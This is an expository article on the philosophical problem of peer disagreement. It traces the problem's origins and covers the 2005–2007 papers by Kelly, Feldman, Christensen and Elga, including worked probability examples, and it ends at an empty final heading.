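# The problem of peer disagreement: its origins and the founding papers of 2005–2007

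## What an epistemic peer is, and how peer disagreement became a problem

The problem of peer disagreement belongs to epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief. It concerns two people who are equally good judges of a question and have the same information about it, but reach opposite answers. Should either become less confident on learning that they disagree? Philosophers who hold a conciliatory view say that each should usually move towards the other's opinion, while those who hold a steadfast view say that one may often go on believing as before. The debate in its present form goes back to four papers: Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), a 2006 paper by Richard Feldman, David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) and Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006, printed in 2007).

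The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives this example. You remember the family piano standing in the living room. Your sister, who grew up in the same house and whose memory is about as good as yours, remembers it in the den. You can keep believing that it stood in the living room, switch to disbelieving it, or suspend judgement, which means doing neither. It often helps to use a finer scale of credence, or degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Your credence might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after you talk to your sister. People can also have different credences without holding flatly opposite beliefs. Christensen gives the example of two weather forecasters who study the same data and arrive at 55% and 45% for rain tomorrow.

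The debate also distinguishes first-order from higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim, as the evening weather report bears on whether it will rain. Higher-order evidence bears on what the first-order evidence supports, or on how well somebody has judged it. Christensen gives the case of a professor who reads that professors vastly overrate their own teaching. The study contains nothing about his lectures, but it gives him reason to distrust his own judgment of them, so he should be less sure that they are good. A peer's contrary opinion looks like higher-order evidence, because she has no facts that you lack, but you learn from her disagreement that one of you has probably made a mistake.

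The question is how people should respond to peer disagreement. Social psychologists study how people do respond, and Kelly cites Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s as the classic work on the pull towards consensus within groups. Whether that pull is healthy or cowardly depends on how people should respond. Kelly also sets aside the suspicion that endless disagreement shows there is no fact to disagree about. In his example, historians disagree about whether a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union played a part in Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb, but there is still a fact about whether it did.

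### Older answers

The idea that disagreement should weaken our confidence is ancient. Sextus Empiricus, the main surviving source for the Greek sceptics, recorded an argument from dispute: when ordinary people and philosophers disagree about a claim and nobody can decide between them, we can neither accept nor reject it, so we end up suspending judgement. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, made the idea more precise in *The Methods of Ethics*. If my judgement conflicts with yours, one of us has made an error, and if I have no more reason to suspect you than myself, comparing the two judgements leaves me in "a state of neutrality". Almost everything in the later debate depends on that second condition, and in particular on whether my own reasoning about the disputed matter can count as a reason to suspect you. According to Kelly, Keith Lehrer went further in 1976, holding that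 people who share their information and have even minimal respect for one another as judges cannot rationally disagree, and should keep revising their views until they agree.

In the same year the game theorist Robert Aumann published what looks like a proof. He made three assumptions about the people involved:

1. They update by Bayesian conditionalisation. On learning evidence E, a person's new credence in a hypothesis H equals the credence she previously had in H on the supposition of E, written P(H | E).
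2. They have common priors, meaning that they start from the same probabilities before any evidence comes in.
3. They have common knowledge of each other's opinions: each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows hers, and so on up.

Aumann showed that such people cannot knowingly disagree. Later economists weakened some of his assumptions, but according to Kelly they all still relied on common priors.

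Kelly thinks that Aumann's theorem, despite appearances, does not settle the matter against steadfast views, because it covers only people who would agree if they had the same evidence. It assumes that people share a prior probability function P, which amounts to agreeing in advance about what every possible piece of evidence would show. If two such people have the same evidence E and update correctly, both will assign the hypothesis H the probability P(H | E). Peers who disagree already have the same evidence, so either their priors differed or at least one of them made a mistake in updating, and the theorem assumes that neither happened.

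Kelly is right about the theorem, but he recognizes that the idea behind it is harder to dismiss. In Aumann's setting, your opinion matters to me because it may reflect information I lack. Suppose I defer to you for that reason, and you then give me the information. I was already trusting you to weigh it competently, so why should your judgment stop counting once I can weigh it myself? Kelly raises this argument on his opponents' behalf before answering it, and it has force even without the theorem.

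### From religion to everything else

Nathan King's *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence* traces the general philosophical debate about peer disagreement to a narrower one in the 1980s and 1990s about religious diversity. The question there was whether a Christian who knows how many thoughtful people are Buddhists or atheists can reasonably stay a Christian.

The term "epistemic peer" comes from Gary Gutting's *Religious Belief and Religious Skepticism* (1982). Among his critics, Alvin Plantinga gives the fullest account of his argument, in *The Charge of Moral Arbitrariness*, part of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). Gutting imagines a neutral observer of two peers. One has the intuition that a claim is true, the other has the intuition that it is false, and nothing suggests that either is more likely to be right. The observer should plainly withhold judgement. Gutting thinks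 the two peers should too, since the only thing either could add is that one of the intuitions is their own. He calls preferring an intuition for that reason "epistemological egoism" and finds it as arbitrary as ethical egoism.

Gutting thought believers could keep their beliefs despite disagreement, but he distinguished two kinds of assent. Decisive assent ends the search for reasons on either side, while interim assent puts a person on one side of the dispute but commits her to keep discussing it. Someone who knows that others disagree may give decisive assent only if she has a good argument, but she may give interim assent without one. Gutting thought that religious experience does provide a good argument for God, vaguely conceived as a good and powerful being who cares about us and has revealed himself, so a believer may assent decisively to that much. He found no comparable argument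 for specific doctrines, such as the Incarnation or God's being all-powerful, so she may give them only interim assent. This fits a little awkwardly with the neutral observer, who was supposed to withhold judgement altogether, because a person who takes a side even provisionally is not neutral.

Plantinga makes a different objection. He says nobody reasons "this is my intuition, therefore it is true"; the claim simply seems right when one thinks about it. He also questions the demand for a good argument. If the argument only has to satisfy one's own community, Christians can meet the demand trivially. If its premises must be ones the opponent accepts, the dispute will resume over the premises, and nobody could ever give decisive assent in a fundamental disagreement. Plantinga thinks we may be entirely sure that racial bigotry is wrong even if we share no premises with a member of the Ku Klux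 Klan. That example is weaker than it looks, because few of us regard the Klansman as our equal in moral judgement. His second example is better: he is completely sure that it would be wrong to advance his career by lying about colleagues, but he knows people he deeply respects who think that nothing is really right or wrong. After hearing them out as sympathetically as he can, he still thinks they are mistaken, and he cannot see what he has done wrong.

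He also argues that the charge applies to those who make it. Their principle is that you should not believe a claim if you know that others reject it and you cannot find arguments to persuade them. Many people reject this principle, and its supporters cannot persuade them, so by their own rule the supporters should not believe it.

Gutting returned to the worry in *The Catholic and the Calvinist* (1985), a dialogue whose characters, he warns, do not always speak for him. The Catholic asks how anyone can find it obvious that belief in God needs no supporting reasons, when so many honest and intelligent people have thought hard about it and don't find it obvious. The Calvinist replies that he need only worry about what is clear to him. Philosophers of religion also took up the term "epistemic peer". *Epistemic peer conflict and religious belief*, a reply to David Basinger, disputes his rule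 that believers who face widespread conflict among peers have at least a prima facie duty to try to resolve it.

In 1996, Peter van Inwagen extended the problem beyond religion. In the passage that Christensen quotes, he observes that philosophers hold views about matters such as universals and the mind even though other philosophers, at least as well qualified by every external measure, reject those views. A philosopher who thought it impermissible to hold a view in the face of such disagreement would have to become a "philosophical skeptic", someone who has listened to many debates and never declared a winner. Van Inwagen knows of no such philosopher. He says that anyone who doesn't want to become one must grant that a person can be justified in accepting a philosophical thesis that their equals deny. He applies the point to politics and then to religion, his target all along, arguing that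 believers may keep their opinions if the rest of us may keep ours.

Van Inwagen's argument presents a choice and does not strictly refute conciliatory views, since someone could accept that philosophers ought to be much less sure of themselves. But he did establish that nearly everyone shares the believer's predicament, and defenders of conciliatory views have since had to address how much confidence their views would require people to give up.

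### Four definitions of a peer

So far "peer" has meant, loosely, an equal. The authors fill this in differently, and the differences matter.

| Author | What makes someone your peer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Gutting (1982) | Equal intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues | The facts about the two of you |
| Kelly | Equal general virtues, plus equal familiarity with the evidence and arguments on the question | The facts about the two of you |
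| Christensen | Equal evidence and equal skill in reacting to it, on this topic | What you have good reason to believe |
| Elga | Equal chance of being mistaken, supposing that the two of you disagree | What you think |

The last column distinguishes being a peer from being counted as one. Elga took the word "peer" from Gutting by way of Kelly and knowingly changed its use. He starts from whom you *count* as a peer because evidence can mislead. If you have excellent grounds for thinking a wise adviser foolish, it is reasonable to rely on those grounds. Christensen's view falls in between, since the other person need not actually be your equal, but you need good reason to think they are.

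The definitions usually apply to the same people, but not always. Suppose two doctors, Ruth and Paul, trained together and read the same journals and charts, and everyone who knows them considers them equally clever and careful. They have disagreed about ten diagnoses. Later tests proved one of them right each time, and in eight of the ten cases it was Ruth. Neither knows why. Now they disagree about an eleventh diagnosis.

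Ruth and Paul are peers by Gutting's list, and also by Kelly's definition unless one insists that the record must reflect some hidden difference in a virtue. Christensen's description excludes Paul, because it requires that Ruth know of no general reason to expect either of them to do better on this sort of question, and the fact that Paul was wrong in eight of the ten cases is such a reason. Elga's definition excludes him too. If Ruth projects the record, she will put the chance that Paul is the mistaken one at 0.8. If she more cautiously treats every possible rate of error as equally likely before updating on the ten cases, she gets (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The record might be luck, since two perfectly matched doctors would produce one at least this bad for Paul about one time in eighteen. Strong independent evidence that they are equals should therefore move her estimate back towards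 0.5.

Paul may still be almost as good a doctor as Ruth. Suppose that they also agreed on 1,000 other patients and were right about all of them. Then Ruth has been right 99.8% of the time and Paul 99.2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates "likelihood peers", who are equally likely to answer a question correctly, from "conditional peers", who are equally likely to be right given that they disagree. Ruth and Paul are very nearly likelihood peers but are far from being conditional peers. When deciding what to do about a disagreement, it is more useful to know whether two people are conditional peers.

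One objection to Elga's definition is that people often have no such number. Two philosophers arguing about free will, for example, have no scorecard like the doctors'. Robert Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that in most real disputes, a person asked which side is more likely to be mistaken would honestly have to say "I don't know". But people do have a rough sense of how the other person compares in ability, care and knowledge of the subject, and Whitaker thinks that this can be enough to make it reasonable to call someone a peer.

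### Are there any real peers?

If peers must have the same evidence, there may be very few of them. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, uses this point against the argument that we should suspend judgement on our most cherished opinions because our peers reject them. He says the argument applies only if two people really disagree, have the same relevant evidence, are equally disposed to respond to it well, and have good reason to think they meet these conditions. To show what this would take, he imagines two philosophers, modelled on van Inwagen and David Lewis, who read the same books and articles about free will, attend the same conferences, and log their hours of study until the logs match. Hardly anyone does this. The example also treats only arguments as evidence. If intuitions and experiences count too, the two philosophers cannot share all their evidence even in principle.

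Kelly anticipated this difficulty. In a footnote, he compares being peers with being the same height. No two people are the same height if measured finely enough, but many are by ordinary standards. He suspects that ordinary standards for intelligence and thoughtfulness are just as loose. King considers a similar objection, that he is being pedantic, and replies that if peers can differ slightly, one of them may sometimes reasonably keep their view because of such a difference. The rule that peers must suspend judgement would then fail.

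The height comparison seems sound for general abilities, where a small difference usually has a small effect. It is less convincing for evidence, because one extra test result can overturn a diagnosis even when two doctors share the rest of the file. The rarity of exact peers should not reassure us much, and King does not claim that it should. In a great many disputes, it is unclear whether we are better placed than the people who disagree with us, and that alone is some reason for doubt.

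### The order of the drafts

The publication dates of the four papers are misleading about who was answering whom, because the authors read one another's drafts. By July 2004, Feldman was circulating a manuscript called "Reasonable Religious Disagreements", which is separate from his 2006 paper. Christensen presented his paper at Princeton that autumn, three years before it was published. Kelly, who published first, in 2005, thanks the other three for discussion or correspondence. Elga discusses Kelly's published paper and the drafts by Christensen and Feldman in his final manuscript, which he finished on 16 August 2006. In the published version of his own paper, Christensen replies to Kelly and credits Elga with a phrase from their correspondence.

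## Kelly and Feldman: keep the belief or suspend judgement

Kelly's is the only one of the four founding papers that defends standing firm. Suppose I have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments on a question and reached an answer, and then I learn that a peer strongly disagrees. Kelly holds that the bare fact of our disagreement doesn't tend to make it any less rational for me to stand by my answer. He adds that keeping my belief with full confidence may even be the only reasonable response.

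In Kelly's view, which of us may reasonably keep our belief typically depends on who judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports my answer, I may keep it, and you should have accepted it before we ever spoke. If it supports yours, I was already being unreasonable before I learned that you disagreed. Elga later called this the right-reasons view. An obvious objection is that I often can't tell which case I am in, since both of us feel that we have read the evidence properly. Kelly more or less accepts this difficulty, replying that people are extremely fallible about what their evidence supports and that disagreement just makes this easier to notice.

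### Kelly's arguments in 2005

The case against Kelly rests on symmetry. Neither of us is cleverer or better informed, so I seem to have no more reason to favour my own view than Gutting's neutral observer has. Kelly replies that this subtly begs the question, because it includes only the ways we were equal before we looked at the evidence. We have since looked at it and, as I see it, you misjudged it. How well someone has weighed the evidence is plainly relevant to how far I should trust their verdict, so Kelly sees no reason why it shouldn't break the tie. I needn't think you are a worse judge in general, just as one chess player can beat another decisively even though they are equally skilled.

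The chess comparison shows that a peer can do worse on a particular occasion, which nobody denies. But chess players can see who won by looking at the board. I can judge that I reasoned better than you only by relying on my own reading of the evidence, and if I have misread it, your supposed mistake will look just as obvious to me. Kelly accepts this, but thinks the actual quality of our reasoning determines which of us is justified, even if neither of us can prove to the other who reasoned better. His opponents think I need a reason to suspect you that doesn't come from the reasoning under dispute.

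Kelly next considers people who might have disagreed but don't. Suppose a tyrant has killed everyone who would have rejected your view. Their absence doesn't make the view any safer, so merely possible dissent can matter as much as actual dissent. Possible dissent doesn't always matter, since a madman might deny anything. Kelly suggests that it matters to the extent that the imagined dissenters would have good reasons. But then we should examine those reasons, and it makes no difference whether anybody actually accepts them.

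Kelly illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A nearly infallible predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Kelly supposes that the philosophers who know the arguments divide about evenly. He then imagines a world with exactly the same arguments, where everyone who has studied the problem happens to favour taking one box, though their brains work like ours. A student there reads everything on both sides. Kelly finds it extremely dubious that she should reach a different conclusion than she would in ours, because she could consider our world, where her peers defend taking both boxes.

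He also gives a real example. Hardly any living philosopher believes that we don't know whether other people have minds, but nobody thinks that the scarcity of such sceptics refutes their arguments.

The Newcomb story depends on Kelly's stipulation that the unanimity is a fluke, but the student doesn't know it is one. If a thousand capable people separately work through the arguments and all reach the same conclusion, a likely explanation is that the arguments for it are better. Merely possible opinions give her no evidence of this, just as a reading that a good thermometer could have shown but didn't gives you no evidence of the temperature.

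In the double-counting argument, Kelly accepts that if you are generally reasonable and believe a hypothesis H because of evidence E, your belief is some evidence that E is good evidence for H. He is less sure that your belief is also evidence for H itself. When you list your reasons for believing H, you mention the contents of E but not the fact that you believe H. If I have E too and add your belief to my list, I am counting as a reason something that you don't count yourself, and I seem to be counting E twice.

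Kelly compares an insurer that charges teenagers more because, as a group, they drive more recklessly. If the insurer knew exactly how recklessly one particular teenager drove, it would have no further use for her age. Statisticians say that the facts about her driving "screen off" her age: once you have them, adding her age doesn't change the probability of a crash. Perhaps having E screens off your opinion in the same way, so that

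P(H | E and you believe H) = P(H | E).

Kelly does not call this decisive, and he is right to be cautious. He also mentions the legal rule that a court with the original document will not admit a transcription of it. But suppose the original is barely legible, and the judge reads "seventy" where a transcriber with equally good eyesight read "seventeen". The transcription is still some evidence of what the original says, because the judge may have misread it. The evidence about free will or about Truman's motives is hard to interpret in much the same way.

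Finally, Kelly grants for the sake of argument that opinions do count as evidence about H. You believed H because of E, which does support H, while I misjudged E and believed not-H. After we talk, our total evidence consists of E, the fact that you believe H and the fact that I believe not-H. Kelly says that if the two opinions get equal weight, H remains more probable than its denial, because E is still part of the evidence.

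To illustrate with invented numbers, not Kelly's, suppose E supports H at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that people like us are three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false, and likewise for not-H. You believe H, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, and I believe not-H, which brings them back down to 4 to 1. Our opinions cancel, so if you started at 0.8, you needn't move.

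A conciliatory philosopher can accept the arithmetic but will reject the assumption that we may enter 0.8 as the contribution of E. We disagree about how strongly E supports H, and 0.8 is your answer. Suppose I think that E supports H at only 0.2. If nothing except our own disputed reasoning favours either reading, each reading gets a probability of one half, and the credence is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. Treated this way, our opinions are evidence about how strongly E supports H, so we can't simply add them to E as separate evidence. Kelly could reply that E supports H at 0.8, whatever we think. But that reply restates the right-reasons view, so the argument will mostly persuade people who already hold it.

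Kelly thinks disagreement can be useful. Following Mill, Hayek and Feyerabend, he says that a diversity of opinion may produce better evidence in the long run. Real opponents can also force us to notice how strong their case is, although having defenders does not make the case any stronger.

Many of Kelly's own peers reject his thesis, including some who follow it in practice. He admits that this unsettles him, but thinks it wouldn't if he were more rational. His thesis implies that their disagreement is no reason to doubt the thesis itself, though he doesn't make much of this consistency. He imagines giving in one day, after a talk at which every questioner thinks he is clearly wrong. His present self would regard that as craven, but his later self, by then convinced that disagreement is a reason to change one's mind, would regard it as a victory for rationality.

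### Kelly's later view

Kelly later changed his mind in part. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, a longer version of which appeared in 2010, Kelly (2011) imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture that has long interested her profession. The proof is correct and she is, rightly, almost certain of it. She shows it to a colleague, who examines it carefully and declares it unsound. Three more colleagues separately reach the same verdict, and in the end the proof convinces nobody. She would be unreasonable to remain almost certain, even though the proof is correct. And if all these colleagues together should lower her confidence, the first should already have lowered it a little. Otherwise she would be exactly as confident when she approached the second colleague as when she approached the first, and the same would be true for each colleague after that.

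This is a substantial change from Kelly's 2005 view. He doubted then that a peer's opinion bears on H once you have the evidence behind it, mainly because of the double-counting argument. Now he thinks it typically does, because you can't reasonably be certain that your peer is the one who made the mistake, even when that is true. But judging E correctly still counts for something. On this view, which he calls the total evidence view, what you should believe depends both on E and on what you and your peers made of it.

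Kelly's main target is now the equal weight view, which he takes to require peers to split the difference. Suppose that your credence is 0.2, mine is 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.2. Kelly finds it implausible that we should both move the same distance, to 0.5, when only one of us made a mistake. Or suppose that the evidence supports 0.3 and we both misjudge it, arriving at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, once we split the difference, 0.8 is the reasonable credence. Kelly doubts that two people can make a bad belief reasonable by averaging their credences.

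Kelly is more lenient towards mistaken peers when there are many of them. If many generally reliable people make the same mistake, their agreement can outweigh E, and it will typically be reasonable for them to believe the result, provided they reached it separately. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that almost everyone of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, between what is true by meaning alone and what isn't), while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. When students believe something because their teacher does, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. The number of people on each side of an old dispute may therefore be weak evidence of which side is right.

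Kelly also now rejects the idea that equal and opposite opinions cancel, as they did in the 0.8 example. He says they move the reasonable credence towards agnosticism, to somewhere between 0.5 and whatever E alone supported, because they leave a greater proportion of our total evidence favouring agnosticism. That reason seems doubtful. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about who robbed a bank, the fingerprints are still as strong evidence as they were before. A better reason, suggested by the mathematician's case, is that disagreement is a sign that you may have misread E. If you end up 75% confident in your reading of 0.8 over my reading of 0.2, your credence should be (0.75 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.65. It is hard to say where the 75% comes from, and Kelly denies that there is any general answer about which kind of evidence counts for more.

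### Feldman's case for suspending judgement

Feldman's "Epistemological Puzzles about Disagreement", which appeared in the collection *Epistemology Futures* in 2006, reaches the opposite conclusion to the one Kelly had just published. It considers cases where it is reasonable to think that someone as sensible, serious and careful as you has reviewed the same information and come to a contrary conclusion. In the passage that Kelly quotes, Feldman writes that "an honest description of the situation acknowledges its symmetry". Feldman concludes that the two views aren't both reasonable and that yours is not privileged, so you should suspend judgement.

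The cases that follow come from Feldman's companion paper, *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), which starts from a course he co-taught to philosophy and religion students. The students disagreed about God, respected one another, and concluded that reasonable people can disagree. Feldman, who describes himself as a complacent atheist, wondered what this could mean. He asks whether peers who have discussed a question fully and withheld nothing relevant can both be reasonable in holding opposite beliefs, and whether either of them can think, "I'm right, but your belief is reasonable too."

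Feldman is asking whether people who disagree are justified in their beliefs, not whether they are reasonable people in general, whether their beliefs do them good, or how they should act. Two travellers at an unmarked fork may sensibly take different roads, but neither is justified in believing that he has picked the right one.

Feldman imagines a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and comparable evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them can be guilty. Feldman says that she must suspend judgement, because the evidence against Lefty is also evidence that Righty is innocent. The case leads him to the Uniqueness Thesis: a body of evidence justifies at most one of a set of competing propositions, and at most one attitude (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement) towards any particular proposition. If this is right, two detectives with the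 same evidence can't both be reasonable in accusing different men.

The detectives might disagree because they weigh the evidence differently. Lefty has embezzled from the firm, Righty may have had an affair, and each detective finds a different fact more telling. Feldman replies that the same question then arises about their weightings. Either they have reasons for them, which they can discuss, or they have none and should admit it. He says the same about religious and scientific outlooks. Once people know about rival starting points, they need a reason to prefer their own. This standard is demanding because reasons eventually run out. Someone who has to suspend judgement whenever that happens will have few beliefs left, and may have to suspend judgement about the Uniqueness Thesis too.

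People may also have evidence that they can't share, such as a religious experience or a strong sense that the arguments favour their side. Feldman answers with a case about eyesight. You and I are looking out of a window onto a quad, with comparable vision, and each knows the other to be honest. I seem to see the dean standing there, and you seem to see nobody. Before we speak, we are both reasonable. Afterwards we should both suspend judgement, since something weird is going on and we have no idea which of us has the problem. Likewise, the theist knows that the atheist has a contrary insight, and "evidence of evidence is evidence". Feldman thinks that preferring an insight because it is mine looks like stubbornness.

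Kelly has a good reply to cases like this, although his own example is two spectators who see different horses win a close race. He agrees that they should suspend judgement. But they started with different evidence, because the race looked different to each of them, and their pooled evidence is balanced. It doesn't follow that people should suspend judgement when they had the same evidence all along and one of them misjudged it.

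If the sense that an argument works is like a visual appearance, the theist and the atheist are in the same position as the two people at the window. But that sense may be only a verdict on the evidence. A verdict can be mistaken, and whoever reached the correct one need not give both verdicts equal weight. Kelly relied on something like this second view in 2005, when he pointed out that people don't list their own beliefs among their reasons.

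### What the Uniqueness Thesis proves

Uniqueness alone does not establish Feldman's conclusion that both people should suspend judgement. It implies that two people with the same evidence and opposite beliefs cannot both be justified, but not which of them is at fault, or that both should give way. In 2005 Kelly could have accepted it without difficulty: the evidence supports one answer, whoever gave that answer is reasonable, and the other person should change. Feldman calls this "the hard line" and thinks it is correct for some disputes, such as those over astrology or a moral outlook that prizes cruelty.

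Feldman therefore needs a further argument, which concerns two propositions: that God exists, and that the shared evidence supports God's existence. The theist accepts both and the atheist denies both. After their discussion, each knows that a peer reads the evidence the other way, and Feldman finds it hard to see why either would be better justified about what it supports. He also finds it hard to imagine someone who is justified in believing in God but should suspend judgement about whether her evidence supports that belief. The propositions "sink or swim together", so the theist and the atheist should each suspend judgement on both.

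This is a difficulty for Kelly's 2005 position in particular. Kelly accepted that a peer's opinion could affect what I believe about my evidence, but he doubted that it should affect what I believe about H. If it affected only the first, I might end up thinking "H is true, but I have no idea whether my evidence supports it". That is an uncomfortable thing to think, and by 2010 Kelly had moved away from his 2005 position.

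Feldman admits that he can't say precisely which disputes call for the hard line, and he doesn't say which kind his students were having. He suggests that in the difficult ones our evidence is modest to begin with, so a peer's dissent is enough to offset it, which is close to Kelly's later view. Feldman could defend his own atheism if he were justified in explaining religious belief away, perhaps as the product of some psychological need, but he concedes that such conjectures are highly speculative. He says that people may go on defending the views that seem right to them, even if they aren't justified in believing them.

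The detective's case shows at most that evenly balanced evidence calls for suspending judgement, while the Uniqueness Thesis covers every body of evidence. Kelly offers a marginal case against the thesis. Suppose the evidence is just barely enough to justify my belief that it will rain tomorrow, and you are slightly more cautious and will believe it if the evidence gets a little stronger. Kelly doubts that you must be less reasonable than I am. The thesis becomes harder to accept if we apply it to credences, because then exactly one number is right. In Bayesian terms, there would be a single rational set of prior probabilities, and Kelly reports that even Bayesians with strict views about priors typically reject that.

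He argues, however, that anyone who accepts the equal weight view needs the credence version of uniqueness. Suppose my credence is 0.7, yours is slightly lower, and we have both recognised all along that either is perfectly reasonable. He sees no reason why meeting each other should make us change. This is persuasive for small differences, but someone could think the evidence permits both 0.7 and 0.68 without thinking it permits both 0.9 and 0.1. On that view, peers as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1 would still know that at least one of them had gone wrong.

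Kelly has another reason for preferring credences to Feldman's three attitudes. Suspending judgement looks like a fair compromise between a theist and an atheist, but if an atheist and an agnostic disagree, it requires only the atheist to change their view. If the atheist's credence that God exists is 0.1 and the agnostic's is 0.5, they can compromise at 0.3.

Earl Conee, Feldman's colleague and collaborator at Rochester, rejects a closely related uniqueness principle in *Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010). The principle is that people who know they share all the rational considerations about a proposition cannot be justified in taking different attitudes to it. Conee argues that such people may still rationally regard themselves as having different evidence, which can justify their different attitudes.

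### Evidentialism as the only rule

In *Evidentialism, Higher-Order Evidence, and Disagreement* (2009), Feldman argues that the only true general principle about how to respond to disagreement is evidentialism, the thesis that a person is justified in believing a proposition if and only if her evidence on balance supports it. He adds that higher-order evidence can often profoundly affect whether a belief is justified. On this view, when suspending judgement is right, the reason is that the evidence, including the peer's opinion, is balanced. By 2010 Kelly could agree with nearly all of this. They still differ over how much weight a peer's opinion carries, especially when one has good evidence and has in fact judged it correctly.

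Robert Fogelin claimed that people cannot rationally resolve "deep" disagreements, meaning those about fundamental principles. In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman replies that they can, because he counts it as a rational resolution when both sides rationally suspend judgement, even though this leaves the disputed question unanswered.

Kelly and Feldman both returned to the subject in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Disagreement*, edited by Baghramian, Carter and Cosker-Rowland. Feldman surveys the possible answers and suggests that we can't choose well among them until we are clear about what disagreement is and what peers are. Kelly goes back to Sidgwick's remark about conflicting judgements and treats much of the modern literature as a response to it. In the same volume, Michael Titelbaum takes up the differing starting points that Feldman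 had dismissed, and argues that philosophers have misunderstood disagreements between people who rely on different rational standards.

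## Christensen and the restaurant check

Christensen begins his case for giving way with the example of a restaurant check. Five people, including you and a friend, agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split the total evenly, ignoring who drank more of the wine. Everyone can see the bill clearly. You and your friend each work out the shares mentally. You become highly confident that each person owes $43, and she becomes highly confident that it's $45. The two of you have done this many times. You usually agree, and when you don't, she is right as often as you are. This time, neither of you is especially tired, has had more wine or coffee than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual.

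Christensen thinks it is quite clear that you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He adds that, perhaps less obviously, you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

A simple calculation, not Christensen's own, supports him. Suppose you and your friend are each right 99% of the time and your mistakes are independent. The chance that you are right and she is wrong is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The chance that you are both wrong is 0.0001, and we can assume that you then give different wrong answers. So you disagree with probability 0.0199, or at about one dinner in fifty, and when you do, the probability that you are right is 0.0099/0.0199, just under 50%. You are still excellent at arithmetic, but you disagree only when at least one of you has made a mistake, and in those cases you are no more likely to be right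 than she is.

Christensen extends the verdict to matters of judgement with the case of two weather forecasters, one of whom puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Their data don't entail an answer, and applying their models takes judgements of similarity as well as calculation. Their past forecasts have been equally accurate. Christensen thinks each should obviously move towards the other's forecast, unless one has some special reason to think she had an advantage this time.

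Graham Oppy, in *Disagreement* (2010), accepts the verdict on the restaurant but doubts that it carries over to forecasters or diagnosing doctors, whose judgements rest on years of experience that they can't fully share. He imagines twenty judges, each of whom gets a different 5% of cases wrong. If they suspend judgement whenever a peer disagrees, they will suspend it every time, whereas a judge who ignores the others will be right in 95% of cases. This is a good objection to suspending judgement whenever a single peer dissents, but a judge who gave all twenty opinions equal weight would side with the nineteen who are right in each case and never make a mistake.

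### Why not live and let live?

Christensen considers a "live-and-let-live" attitude, on which peers who disagree can each keep their belief and regard the other's as equally reasonable. He tests it on a case in which you and a colleague are doctors who share a practice, and only two theories could explain a patient's symptoms. Theory A is simpler, while theory B fits the data a little better. You give A 65% and B 35%, and your colleague has the figures reversed. After a long discussion, you find that she cares more about fit and you care more about simplicity.

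Suppose the theories call for incompatible treatments, and the treatment for A is excruciating. If A is 65% likely, you should prescribe it, because the patient's life is at stake. But it seems wrong to put him through it while admitting that the evidence supports your colleague's estimate of 35% just as well. Christensen asks whether you think her way of weighing simplicity against fit generally leads to beliefs as accurate as yours. If it does, you have no reason to expect yours to be more accurate in this case. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why you should call her way equally rational.

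For most of the paper, Christensen therefore assumes a version of Feldman's Uniqueness Thesis for credences, though he allows that the best response to the evidence may be a range of values rather than a single number. He has since decided that he didn't need this assumption. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he imagines that you and a colleague make conflicting forecasts and an oracle tells you that both were perfectly rational. If your colleague has been right as often as you in past disagreements, you still have reason to doubt your forecast, because her disagreement calls your reliability into question whether or not you were rational. This is a better foundation for his view, since the patient also needs his doctor to be right, not merely reasonable.

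### Two principles

Kelly suggested that a peer's wrong answer can itself be the reason to trust her less on this occasion. Christensen partly agrees, since her disagreement is evidence that she has made a mistake, but it is also evidence that you have. Suppose your watch shows 4:10 and your friend's, the same model with an equally good record, shows 4:20. You should now trust both watches less, and it makes no difference that one of them is yours.

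Beliefs differ from watches in that you can feel the force of your own reasoning in a way that you can't feel another person's. But before the forecasters look at the data, each would say that if they end up disagreeing, they are equally likely to be wrong. Each also knows that her own argument will then seem convincing to her, so when it does, she has learned nothing new that favours her.

Some disagreements are different. If your friend insists that her child is the best violinist in the school, you can reasonably put this down to a parent's bias. You know about that bias whether or not this particular child is any good. Christensen draws two principles from the contrast, and admits that they are rough:

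1. Assess the possible explanations of a disagreement in a way that is independent of your own reasoning about the disputed matter.
2. To the extent that your own error then explains the disagreement as well as your friend's error would, move your belief towards hers.

To work out how far you should move towards a colleague's opinion, Christensen returns to the doctors and supposes you know that your colleague is slightly more reliable than you. He thinks you should treat the patient for B, even though only your own reasoning feels compelling to you, and he asks anyone who doubts this to imagine being the patient. So you should move more than halfway towards a colleague who is slightly better, and there seems little reason not to move about halfway towards an equal. A steadfast philosopher could reply that it still matters who read the evidence correctly, but neither doctor can tell which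 of them did, and they still have to choose a treatment.

Christensen later pointed out in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) that moving halfway toward a peer's credence isn't always right. Suppose you settle on a credence of 0.92, a little lower than you otherwise would because you know you make mistakes, and then a peer reports 0.91. Her answer suggests that you didn't make a mistake this time, so your credence should go up.

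### The $450 answer

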